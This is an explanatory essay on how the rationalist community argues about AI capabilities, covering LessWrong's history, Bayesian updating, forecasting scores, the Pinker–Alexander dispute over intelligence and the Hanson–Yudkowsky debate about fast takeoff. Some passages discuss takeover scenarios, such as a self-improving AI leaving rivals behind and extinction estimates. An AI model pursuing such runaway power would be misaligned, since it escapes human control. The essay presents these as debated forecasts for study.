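# How the rationalist community reasons and disagrees about AI capabilities

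## Who are the rationalists, and why do they argue about AI?

The rationalist community is a movement that formed in the late 2000s around a few blogs and especially the internet forum LessWrong. Its members want to reason better, which to them means holding true beliefs more often and making decisions that serve their goals. They borrow from probability theory and from psychological research on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. The name doesn't refer to the rationalism of Descartes, who thought that reason alone could reach some knowledge of the world; these rationalists rely mostly on evidence. Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and local groups meet in cities around the world. They were arguing about machine intelligence well before language models like those behind ChatGPT existed.

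### From a mailing list to a movement

The interest in AI is older than the forum. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the neighbouring effective altruism movement. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that he thought would make an artificial mind benevolent, and the ways its psychology might differ from a human one.

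Yudkowsky also ran SL4, a mailing list for people with similar interests. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the list frustrated him because he thought his correspondents could not reason in ways he found obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes's theorem, then went largely quiet to do research directly. When the research also went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the thinking skills he believed it required. In his 2009 essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he wrote that the institute had bogged down for years, so he took up "the job of creating rationalists".

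He did this by blogging. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to form more accurate beliefs despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. Over the next few years Yudkowsky wrote about 700 posts, which readers call the Sequences, on what counts as evidence, how words mislead, and why people defend conclusions they have already reached. In a 2014 comment he estimated that 60% of the material was standard positions, 25% was ideas that a determined reader could find elsewhere, and 15% was his own. In early 2009 he moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could also write posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length work of fan fiction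 that Yudkowsky was publishing chapter by chapter.

The Sequences became a book, *Rationality*, in 2015, with 333 of the essays by the count in LessWrong's entry on it. In the preface, Yudkowsky writes that his largest mistake was teaching theory when the difficulty lay in practice, and his second was choosing grand, abstract problems as examples. Some of the psychology popular when he wrote, such as the claim that reading a few words about old age makes people walk more slowly, also failed later when other researchers repeated the experiments. He did not list this problem. The ideas about probability and evidence, which are the part that matters for the arguments about AI, did not depend on those experiments.

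Around 2013 many of the best-known writers left LessWrong for their own blogs or for work offline. The most widely read of them was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. He took it down in June 2020, when he learned that a *New York Times* reporter planned to print his full name, and started its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. LessWrong had declined so much by 2016 that some users called it dead. According to the site's own short history, a team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017. A rebuilt version followed in 2018, along with a companion site, the AI Alignment Forum, for technical work on making AI systems pursue what people intend.

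### Why AI was there from the start

Rationalists argue about AI partly because of Yudkowsky's motives. In a footnote to LessWrong's guide for new users, the site's lead moderator writes that one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" in 2009 was to help people think better about AI by helping them reason better. The idea that machines might become powerful and dangerous fairly soon sounded outlandish then, and Yudkowsky thought people could learn to judge outlandish ideas on their merits.

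But the subject matter also overlaps, because a theory of good thinking could serve both as a standard for people and as a sketch of a machine. Yudkowsky's picture of ideal reasoning included Bayes's theorem for revising beliefs, a rule that gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability, and a formula for choosing the action with the best expected result. None of this math is specific to humans. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had combined these parts into AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run.

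That sketch looks dated now. As late as 2011, Yudkowsky described a well-designed general AI as a system that would prove theorems about changes to its own code. Companies went on to build large networks that get their behaviour from training, and their makers cannot work out that behaviour by reading the code. Rationalists now argue about how much of the older theory applies to these systems.

### The organisations, and the neighbours

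The Singularity Institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. For most of its history it did mathematical research on how to build AI systems safely, but it does much less of that today. After ChatGPT's success, MIRI shifted much of its effort to warning the public and policymakers, and in 2024 it launched a programme on the technical side of AI governance. In 2025 it published a briefing on why it believes artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would lead to human extinction by default.

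The Center for Applied Rationality, in Berkeley, runs courses in reasoning techniques. Yudkowsky described it in 2015 as a more systematic attempt to make up for his neglect of practice. The much younger AI Futures Project forecasts the course of AI. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety. Its staff write detailed scenarios, the best known of which is *AI 2027*. They also maintain a numerical model of when AI might speed up AI research, and run exercises in which officials and researchers act out a scenario.

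Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation, shares many people and some money with the rationalists. By July 2022, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, according to the EA Forum. But only 664 of 3,060 respondents (about 22%) to a 2016 survey of LessWrong users called themselves effective altruists. The share of surveyed effective altruists who had first heard of their movement through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to 8.2% in 2020. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have no strong view about AI.

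AI safety, by contrast, is a field of research. Rationalists helped start it and some still work in it, but it now also includes researchers at universities, companies and government institutes who have never read the Sequences.

### Who belongs, and what they agree on

The rationalist community has no formal membership, and people on its edge often call themselves "rationalist-adjacent". In disputes about AI, a workable way to tell who belongs is to look at where people argue and whose norms they follow. By that test, Yudkowsky, Alexander, Habryka and Kokotajlo are members, as are the many less famous people who post on LessWrong and expect answers in its terms. Allies share the community's methods or its worry about AI but don't call themselves rationalists; they include many effective altruists, professional forecasters and safety researchers. Outside critics, such as the computer scientist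 Timnit Gebru, argue from their own disciplines and don't follow the community's norms. Some of them object mostly to the community as a social group, and those objections don't settle whether a given argument about AI is sound. Hanson is hard to classify because he co-founded the blog that the community grew out of but has disputed Yudkowsky's account of AI for nearly as long as the blog has existed.

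Rationalists disagree about AI enough that any sentence beginning "rationalists believe" deserves some distrust. In 2008, on the blog he shared with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvement to come from many contributors and spread through the economy, and they did not settle the question. Today, some members agree with MIRI that extinction is the default outcome, while others doubt that language models will ever amount to general intelligence. Some who have read the Sequences for fifteen years think much of the material on AI in them was wrong.

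In *Rationality*, Yudkowsky wrote that not everyone he taught would care about his own project, and that this was fine. LessWrong's moderators tell newcomers that they may question positions commonly held on the site, provided they respond to the arguments already made there. Members are united mainly by a way of arguing, which centres on a view of probability.

### Probability as a degree of belief

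Rationalists use probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something. This lets them assign probabilities to events that happen once, such as the arrival of a new technology. That is hard to do on another familiar view, which treats probability as a frequency, so that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads because about half of a long run of tosses land that way. A rationalist who says "There is a 10% chance of this by 2030" is reporting her confidence, and others can check a record of many such statements to see whether her confidence was deserved. If things to which she gives 10% happen about one time in ten, her estimates are worth taking seriously.

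Beliefs of this kind should change with new evidence, and Bayes's theorem gives the size of the change. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that a language model has learned a general method for long multiplication, and an 80% chance that it has only memorised worked examples. She gives it a new problem, and it answers correctly. Before seeing the answer, she had estimated that a model with the method would get the problem right 90% of the time, and that one that had only memorised examples would get it right 30% of the time, either by luck or because the problem resembled something in its training data.

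Picture a hundred models that match her beliefs. Twenty have the method, and 18 of those answer correctly. Eighty are memorisers, and 24 of those answer correctly. Of the 42 correct answers, 18 come from models with the method, so Ana should now believe in the method with a probability of 18/42, or about 43%. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

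If the model had got the problem wrong, the same calculation would have lowered her confidence from 20% to about 3%. If a success would raise her confidence, a failure has to lower it, so someone who would count either result as support for his theory isn't testing it.

Now suppose Ben also starts at 20% but thinks that memorisers would pass this test 80% of the time, because the internet is full of similar problems. He sees the same correct answer and moves only to 22%. Ana and Ben agree about what happened, and both did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how likely a memoriser would be to pass. Many real arguments about AI are like this. The theorem doesn't resolve them, but it does show which number the two sides should be arguing about.

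### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next one. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave " Paris" a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave 90%, the loss is 0.11. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

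The result can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The scores come from human ratings or from automatic checks on whether a proof is valid or a piece of code runs. Much recent training uses automatic checks, and it teaches models to write out long stretches of working before they answer. A finished model still produces one token at a time, but it has been trained to do more than imitate text from the internet. People who say that language models "just predict the next word" are sometimes describing how a model produces its output and sometimes how it learned.

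Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Forecasters often use training compute because they can estimate it for both past and planned models, which they can't do for something like insight.

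"Scaling" refers both to a pattern and to a bet on that pattern. As developers add parameters, data and compute, loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. With a plausible exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining reducible loss by about 11%, so steady progress on this measure requires multiplying the spending again and again. The bet is that if developers keep spending, the models will keep acquiring abilities that matter, perhaps all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The pattern doesn't establish this, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and doesn't show which tasks a model with a lower loss will be able to do. Some rationalists accept every published curve and still doubt the bet.

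### What they argue about

Rationalists state their beliefs about AI as probabilities, and the technology changes every few months, so they often argue about how to forecast it. Some extend trends in compute, some look at how long earlier inventions took, and others model how AI research might speed itself up. Their predicted dates for AGI can differ by decades, and much of the dispute is over which method to trust when there is no close precedent.

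Rationalists also debate how people should argue. If Ana and Ben are honest, they can find the number they disagree on in an afternoon, but two people whose careers and reputations are tied to their views of AI may never find it. Rationalists have devised many rules and exercises to help, though it is unclear whether these work in the cases that matter most.

Finally, rationalists argue with outsiders as much as with each other about whether language models understand anything. Gebru and her co-authors called such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings word forms together by probability without reference to meaning. Many rationalists reply that the easiest way to predict text about the world may be to build some internal model of the world, and that people should look for such a model before ruling it out.

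## How do they make a question about machine intelligence precise?

Suppose that Ben, who suspected a language model of memorising its multiplication, now says that AI is not really intelligent, and Ana says that it is. They might disagree about a fact that one of them could check. Or they might agree on every fact but use the word "intelligent" differently, in which case they could argue for years. Rationalists have a few tools for finding out which kind of disagreement they are having, and the oldest come from Yudkowsky's Sequences.

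### From a slogan to a prediction

Yudkowsky's July 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* begins with the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says it does, because it shakes the air. Another says it doesn't, because no brain hears anything. Yudkowsky points out that both would expect to hear the same thing from a recorder left next to the tree, and to see the same trace from an electrode on anybody's scalp. They think they disagree about the world, but no observation would surprise only one of them.

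He accepted beliefs about things nobody can sense directly, such as gravity. Someone who believes that gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second per second, and that a building is 120 metres tall, can work out that a bowling ball dropped from the roof will land after √(2 × 120 / 9.8) seconds, or about five seconds. If the second hand of a clock is on the 12 when she drops the ball, she expects the hand to be near the 1 when she hears the crash. He objected to beliefs that connect only to one another. Alchemists explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which they could use to explain any fire afterwards but not to predict what a fire would do. He therefore advised people to ask which experiences a belief rules out.

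Ben might expect AI systems to pass every exam, do every office job and make scientific discoveries, and still deny that they are intelligent. In that case, his belief rules out nothing about what they will do. He may mean that they have no conscious experience, which is a serious but different question. Or he may expect them to fail at something that people manage, such as tasks unlike anything in their training data. That belief could turn out to be wrong, provided he says which tasks he means before anyone tries them. If he waits, he can always decide afterwards that the training data must have contained something similar.

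### Banning the word

Yudkowsky's next tool is named after Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), he told confused people to stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, and to describe what they would observe and what they think is going on inside the thing. When the two people arguing about the tree in the forest stop using the word "sound", one says that the tree makes vibrations in the air, the other says that it causes no experience of hearing, and each can accept the other's statement.

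The technique can also reveal a disagreement hidden by a shared word. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would say yes if asked whether there would be artificial intelligence within thirty years, and that they would congratulate each other on agreeing. He thought that if they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term, they might find that they expected very different things. People who now agree that "AGI" is five years away could try the same exercise.

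LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* notes that philosophers have a similar procedure called "unpacking", in which they expand a doubtful term into its component ideas. Yudkowsky thought people should see whether they could do without a word before following the usual advice to define it. When people define a word, they keep using it and then argue over who has defined it properly.

Ana and Ben stop using the word "intelligent", along with "smart", "think", "understand" and "reason". Ben says, "Give one of these systems a game it has never met, with the rules and a bit of practice, and an ordinary adult will beat it." Ana says the system would beat most adults. They could still argue about what makes a game new, and then they would have to replace "new" as well. They can stop once they agree on how to check who is right.

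### A question with a deadline and a score

Forecasters add a date and a rule for deciding the answer, which they call the resolution criteria. For example, Ana and Ben might ask whether a publicly available AI system will outscore the median adult in at least 15 of 20 new board games by 31 December 2027. A panel they both trust designs the games in secret. Fifty adults and the AI system each get the rules and ten practice rounds of every game. The panel then publishes the scores. If the panel hasn't published them by the deadline, the question is void.

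Most of the wording is there to prevent the two sides from disagreeing later about what happened. They need to specify whether a system that only paying customers can use counts as "publicly available", and whether a person may help it when it gets stuck. This work is tedious, but people who skip it tend to end up arguing about the result when the question closes.

Ana gives the event a probability of 80% and Ben gives it 20%. A common way to score them is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the probability, and square the result:

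Brier score = (outcome − probability)²

If the AI system wins its 15 games, Ana scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, where lower is better. If the system falls short, they swap scores. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1.

Squaring the error has a useful effect, which is that forecasters do best by saying what they really think. Suppose Ana believes that the chance is q but announces p. Her expected score is

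q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 80% but announces 99% to look bold, her expected score rises from 0.16 to about 0.20.

The score rewards calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, but it also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. If five out of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 50% for each is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 80% for five of the events, and four of them happen. She says 20% for the other five, and one happens. She is just as well calibrated, but she gets a better score of 0.16 because she had some idea which events would happen.

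Ana and Ben need to answer many questions before their scores mean much, because even if Ben is right to say 20%, the event will still happen one time in five. They also have to answer the same questions, because some are easier than others. As Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 post, a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise.

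### Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence

In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". By optimisation he meant steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in the system's preferences. One can measure it by working out what share of the possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one the system got. If only one in 1,024 does, the system has done ten bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

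The term "cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person can watch both and learn from them. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could only play chess. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which works across many domains, since it designed both the bee and the beaver, but took an enormous number of real lives and deaths to do so. Yudkowsky considered it unbelievably stupid by human standards.

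The definition doesn't mention consciousness or any specifically human trait. In a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky looked through 71 definitions that the AI researcher Shane Legg had collected. He dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts" and preferred some of the 18 from people who worked on AI.

But the definition is still inexact. Hanson objected that dividing a system's results by its "resources" made little sense. He said that results depend on many inputs, and that the hard part is working out which of them count as the system's intelligence. Comparing systems across domains raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide how much weight to give chess relative to dam-building.

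Legg and Marcus Hutter make that decision openly. Their definition, which the LessWrong Wiki sets beside Yudkowsky's, is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. No computer can calculate K in general, so nobody can give an AI system this test as it stands. The formula does show that the single number depends on the weights Legg and Hutter chose, and that other weights would reverse the ranking of some pairs of agents.

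### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that much of the alarm about AI depends on treating intelligence as one quantity. In September he published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) in answer to a public challenge. He objected that people who predict doom draw a line from animals through dull and then clever humans to AI, and extend it to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

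He and Alexander had already taken part in email exchanges in 2022 about whether larger language models would keep getting better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Alexander had been more impressed by the abilities of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, while Pinker had been more impressed by its blunders. Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to a report on the letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

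Alexander replied that he needed only the ordinary sense of "intelligence". GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He thinks the series will surpass human intelligence at some point, and he sees no good argument for expecting it to level off just before then.

He also defended the idea of a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a statistical factor called g, the basis of IQ tests. Pinker himself has written in support of g. Alexander says that researchers have found similar factors in rats and primates, that birds have something like it, and that it may depend on little more than the number of neurons.

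For AI systems, he cites a paper by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. He says they found that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing them, in subjects from grammar to software engineering. Such a figure normally describes the whole set of tests, so a particular test may depend on the factor much less. He also points to the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into something like an IQ for models. The index assumes that each model has one level of ability and each benchmark has one level of difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the scores. Because it assumes a single ability, it is weak evidence that there is only one, although the fit could have been terrible and apparently isn't.

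Alexander ends this part of his reply with a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines could never become larger than humans, since size isn't a single quantity. A snake may be many feet long but only a few inches high, and a bubble has a lot of surface but almost nothing in it. Alexander answers that a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. The word "bigger" is vague when one person is tall and the other is fat, but it is clear enough to compare a person with a ship.

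In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, writing at much greater length about intelligence and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism instead of an elixir. Robbins also raises a good question, "Smarter at what?", in response to Alexander's writing about machines smarter than humans.

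### What a common factor can show

The cruise ship analogy works better for comparing GPT-6 with GPT-2 than for comparing it with a person. A ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger no matter how much length counts relative to weight. Alexander says that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way, and if so, that comparison doesn't depend on how much each ability counts either. But comparing GPT-6 with a person does, because today's models are far ahead of most people at some tasks and behind them at others. Alexander accepts this, but expects that if the models keep improving, they will eventually pass people even at the tasks the models do worst. This may well happen, but he is making a forecast about each of those weak abilities, and he could be right about most of them and wrong about a few that matter.

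A common factor also doesn't mean that a single thing inside the system produces it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out about human tests more than a century ago. Imagine 100 small skills that vary independently, and tests that each draw on 60 of them at random. Two such tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Statistical analysis of many such tests will produce a strong general factor, even though the skills are independent. So Pinker could be right that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, and Alexander could also be right about the correlations. The writer Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker in an earlier email exchange that arguments over g had primed people to imagine one linear scale running across species and on to machines, but Thomson's example shows why g alone doesn't establish such a scale.

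The factor has an even simpler explanation in language models. Most of them learn from much of the same text by similar methods, and their developers track the same well-known benchmarks. A company that spends ten times as much on a model tends to raise all its scores at once. The factor may therefore largely reflect how much computation went into each model and how recent its training methods were. Alexander would probably not object, since he thinks scale drives intelligence in models.

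The explanation hardly matters for predicting how the next model will do on similar tests, so long as the companies keep spending. It matters more for work that benchmarks don't cover. Benchmarks tend to use tasks whose answers a program can check, and a high correlation among such tasks is limited evidence of how well a model would, say, run a hospital ward. Alexander says that the leading models are also better at "fuzzy" skills such as situational awareness and working on long tasks. This supports his case, though these skills are harder to measure.

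None of this answers Pinker's point about knowledge, because somebody already knows the answers to most benchmark questions. If a drug does harm only after five years of use, even a brilliant system may have to wait five years to find out, unless it can think of something quicker to measure. Pinker and Alexander could predict, field by field, how much of the work people want from AI requires this kind of waiting, without using the word "intelligence".

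Pinker's objection works against the expectation that a machine will know everything, or that a rising index means every ability must be improving. It is a much weaker reason to expect progress to stop. A collection of mechanisms can improve all at once, and since GPT-3 that is more or less what has happened.

### What precision costs

Ana and Ben's question about board games could get a clear answer without settling the disagreement that led them to write it. Suppose the AI system wins 17 of the 20 games by writing a small program for each one, which plays millions of rounds against itself overnight and then picks the moves. The rules allow this because the limit of ten practice games covers only games against other players. The question resolves as yes, and Ben takes his 0.64. He also says that this wasn't what he meant, because he was talking about learning a game the way a person does.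 Ana replies that writing the program was the clever part.

If they had banned the system from writing code, they would have learned about a restricted version that nobody uses. Any wording leaves something out, so the best they can do is write several questions that would go wrong in different ways and see whether the answers support the same conclusion.

Alexander ran into the problem when he wanted to know whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed. Forecasters need precise questions, so he asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance, and a rival system from Preseen estimated 8.8%. A professional human forecaster estimated 5–10%, depending on how the question's ambiguous wording was interpreted.

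The close agreement is encouraging, but one of FutureSearch's reasons was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across its population, so even a real fall of more than half might be hard to demonstrate. The 7% therefore reflects doubts about the record-keeping as well as the medicine. The answer would also be no if the project cut colds by 40%, even though that would be a great success.

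Some of the probabilities that rationalists care about most can't be scored. By Robbins's account, Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25–30%, but if that happens, nobody will be alive to calculate a Brier score. A good record on other questions is some reason to listen to a person's estimate, but only if skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to an event with no precedent. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". This is partly unfair, because people can at least tell from a number how worried someone is and notice when he changes his mind.

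### Machines that answer the questions

People no longer have a clear lead over machines in forecasting ordinary questions. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. The one Alexander tried used three subordinate agents, cited 212 sources and answered in five minutes, for $8. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on a large forecasting site, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Luck plays a large part in a contest with so few questions, and Alexander called the result a statistical dead heat. By November, AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on the standard comparisons.

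Company founders have told him more exciting stories, including one about a system that turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. He believes them, but points out that a system can also make money by being faster and more diligent than people, so its profits are weaker evidence of good judgement.

Tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but people making decisions more often want to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this kind in about 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. AI systems have improved since, and the institute is working on a new test. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average clever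 person.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy will be bad at the next election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. A bad economy stays bad the following year with a probability of 70%, and a good one turns bad with a probability of 20%, whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy after an opposition victory is then

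(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 53%

After a government victory, the risk is about 33%. A voter who read those two forecasts might think an opposition victory adds twenty percentage points of risk, although in this example the winner has no effect on the risk. The voter wanted a causal forecast, which compares the two election results with everything else held fixed.

Causal forecasts are very hard to score, because history runs only once and nobody sees what the losing side would have done. The institute's researchers are trying to get round this with Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build rival societies. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it as many times as they like, then compare the results with the AI systems' predictions. Real economies are harder to predict than Freeciv, but the experiment may at least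 show how much less accurate the systems are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

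## Should a forecast rest on past cases or on a model of how AI works?

Once Ana and Ben have agreed on a question, they each need a number. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo used a story from Kahneman's past to describe two ways to get one. Kahneman had been on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli schools, and its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Minutes earlier, his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, but the team took eight years to finish.

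The first guess was an inside view, a forecast made by thinking through how this particular case will go. The expert's answer was an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases that ignores nearly everything specific to this one. A post on Overcoming Bias introduced rationalists to the distinction, and many of them concluded that they should use the outside view more than they naturally would.

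The outside view worked for the curriculum because the expert knew of many teams that had tried almost the same thing. Nobody has seen a machine reach general intelligence, so a forecaster has to pick cases that resemble it. Ben might pick past predictions that human-level AI was near, which researchers have made since the 1950s and which kept turning out to be too early. Ana might pick the games and exams that computers mastered much sooner than experts expected. Both lists are accurate, and each supports what the person who picked it already thought. Rationalists call this "reference class tennis". Adding more cases won't settle the dispute, because Ana and Ben disagree about which list AGI belongs on, and they need some idea of how AI works to argue about that.

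The inside view has its own weakness. Someone who builds a detailed model of AI progress can keep adjusting it until the answer looks right, and has no past cases to check it against.

### One name for many methods

By 2021 rationalists were using "outside view" for much more than counting similar cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo, who had once urged people to use the outside view more, listed the meanings he remembered from hundreds of conversations. Some people meant extending a trend or averaging several methods. Others meant deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a bias they suspected in themselves, or distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. His list for "inside view" included both a detailed account of how language models learn and trusting the few people one respects most. Both lists included Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra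 that starts from computing power.

Research on forecasting supports counting similar cases when there are plenty of them. Kokotajlo complained that other methods called "the outside view" were getting undeserved credibility from that research. For example, someone who thinks his friends are biased towards early dates for AGI might move his own date five years later and call this the outside view, even though he chose the five years by gut feeling and didn't look for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of the term he heard involved a reference class. He wanted people to permanently stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they were using.

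A critical reviewer on LessWrong thought that tabooing the term "outside view" went too far. The reviewer argued that people misuse the word "truth" too, and that tabooing a word was meant as an exercise for recovering its meaning. The reviewer also remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" as mostly bad for conversations. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice, to stop and consider saying something more specific, sensible, but he stood by the stronger version. They differed mainly over how the taboo worked in practice, and Kokotajlo suggested a poll.

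Another reader kept both terms, using "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. This version of the distinction is probably the most useful one for disputes about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The reader also thought calling Hanson's best-known argument about AI an "outside view" made it sound stronger than it was.

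### Hanson's three growth rates

Hanson starts from the history of the world economy, which he divides into periods of roughly steady growth. When people lived by hunting and gathering, total output doubled about every 250,000 years. After farming spread, it doubled about every 900 years, and since the industrial revolution it has doubled about every 15 years. The first change made growth roughly 280 times faster, and the second made it 60 times faster. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause of such a jump was machines that could do most human work.

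So Hanson also expected major change, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would end up with the new wealth and power. Britain industrialised first, but it never came close to owning everything industry produced, because other countries copied its methods and traded with it. Hanson expected AI to spread in a similar way. He thought a capable system would need many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, that no single team would invent most of them, and that teams would buy or copy what they lacked.

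The pattern has only two jumps, and the earlier one depends on rough guesses about prehistoric populations. Two cases can suggest that a third is possible, but they are very weak evidence of its size or timing. In the dispute with Yudkowsky, though, Hanson's weakest premise is that innovations will leak. Earlier innovations leaked because people could see a plough or visit a mill, but an AI company can keep its best system on its own computers.

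### Yudkowsky's loop

Yudkowsky based his argument on a mechanism, self-improvement. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain. People then invented writing, science and computers in a few thousand years, but none of these inventions gave them a better brain. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could rewrite its own program would be different, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one.

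He thought a loop like this would either peter out or run away. Growth would be steady and slow enough for people to follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate, which he considered unlikely. He also thought the first project to reach the runaway stage would leave its rivals behind, since a lead of a few weeks would be enough and different AI designs couldn't easily use each other's improvements. He called the result "FOOM". *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical blog post, quotes his 2008 definition, in which "fast" means "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

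The coincidence is the weakest step. Let A stand for how good the AI is, and suppose it improves at a rate of

dA/dt = A^φ

where φ (phi) measures how strongly present ability helps with further improvement. Start with A = 1 and measure time in years. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and A reaches about 22,000 after ten years. If φ is 1.5, A shoots off to infinity after two years, which no real system could do, so something would have to change before then. If φ is 0.5, A is 36 after ten years. It keeps rising, by a smaller percentage each year, and never explodes or stops. Every value of φ between zero and one gives growth of this kind, so there is nothing narrow about the middle ground.

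Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if φ is above one for AI research and stays there long enough to matter. In 2008 he had reasons to suspect this, such as the large difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are broadly similar. But he had no measurement, and in 2013 he wrote a long paper urging people to study these returns.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first to have an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, but twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the result is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

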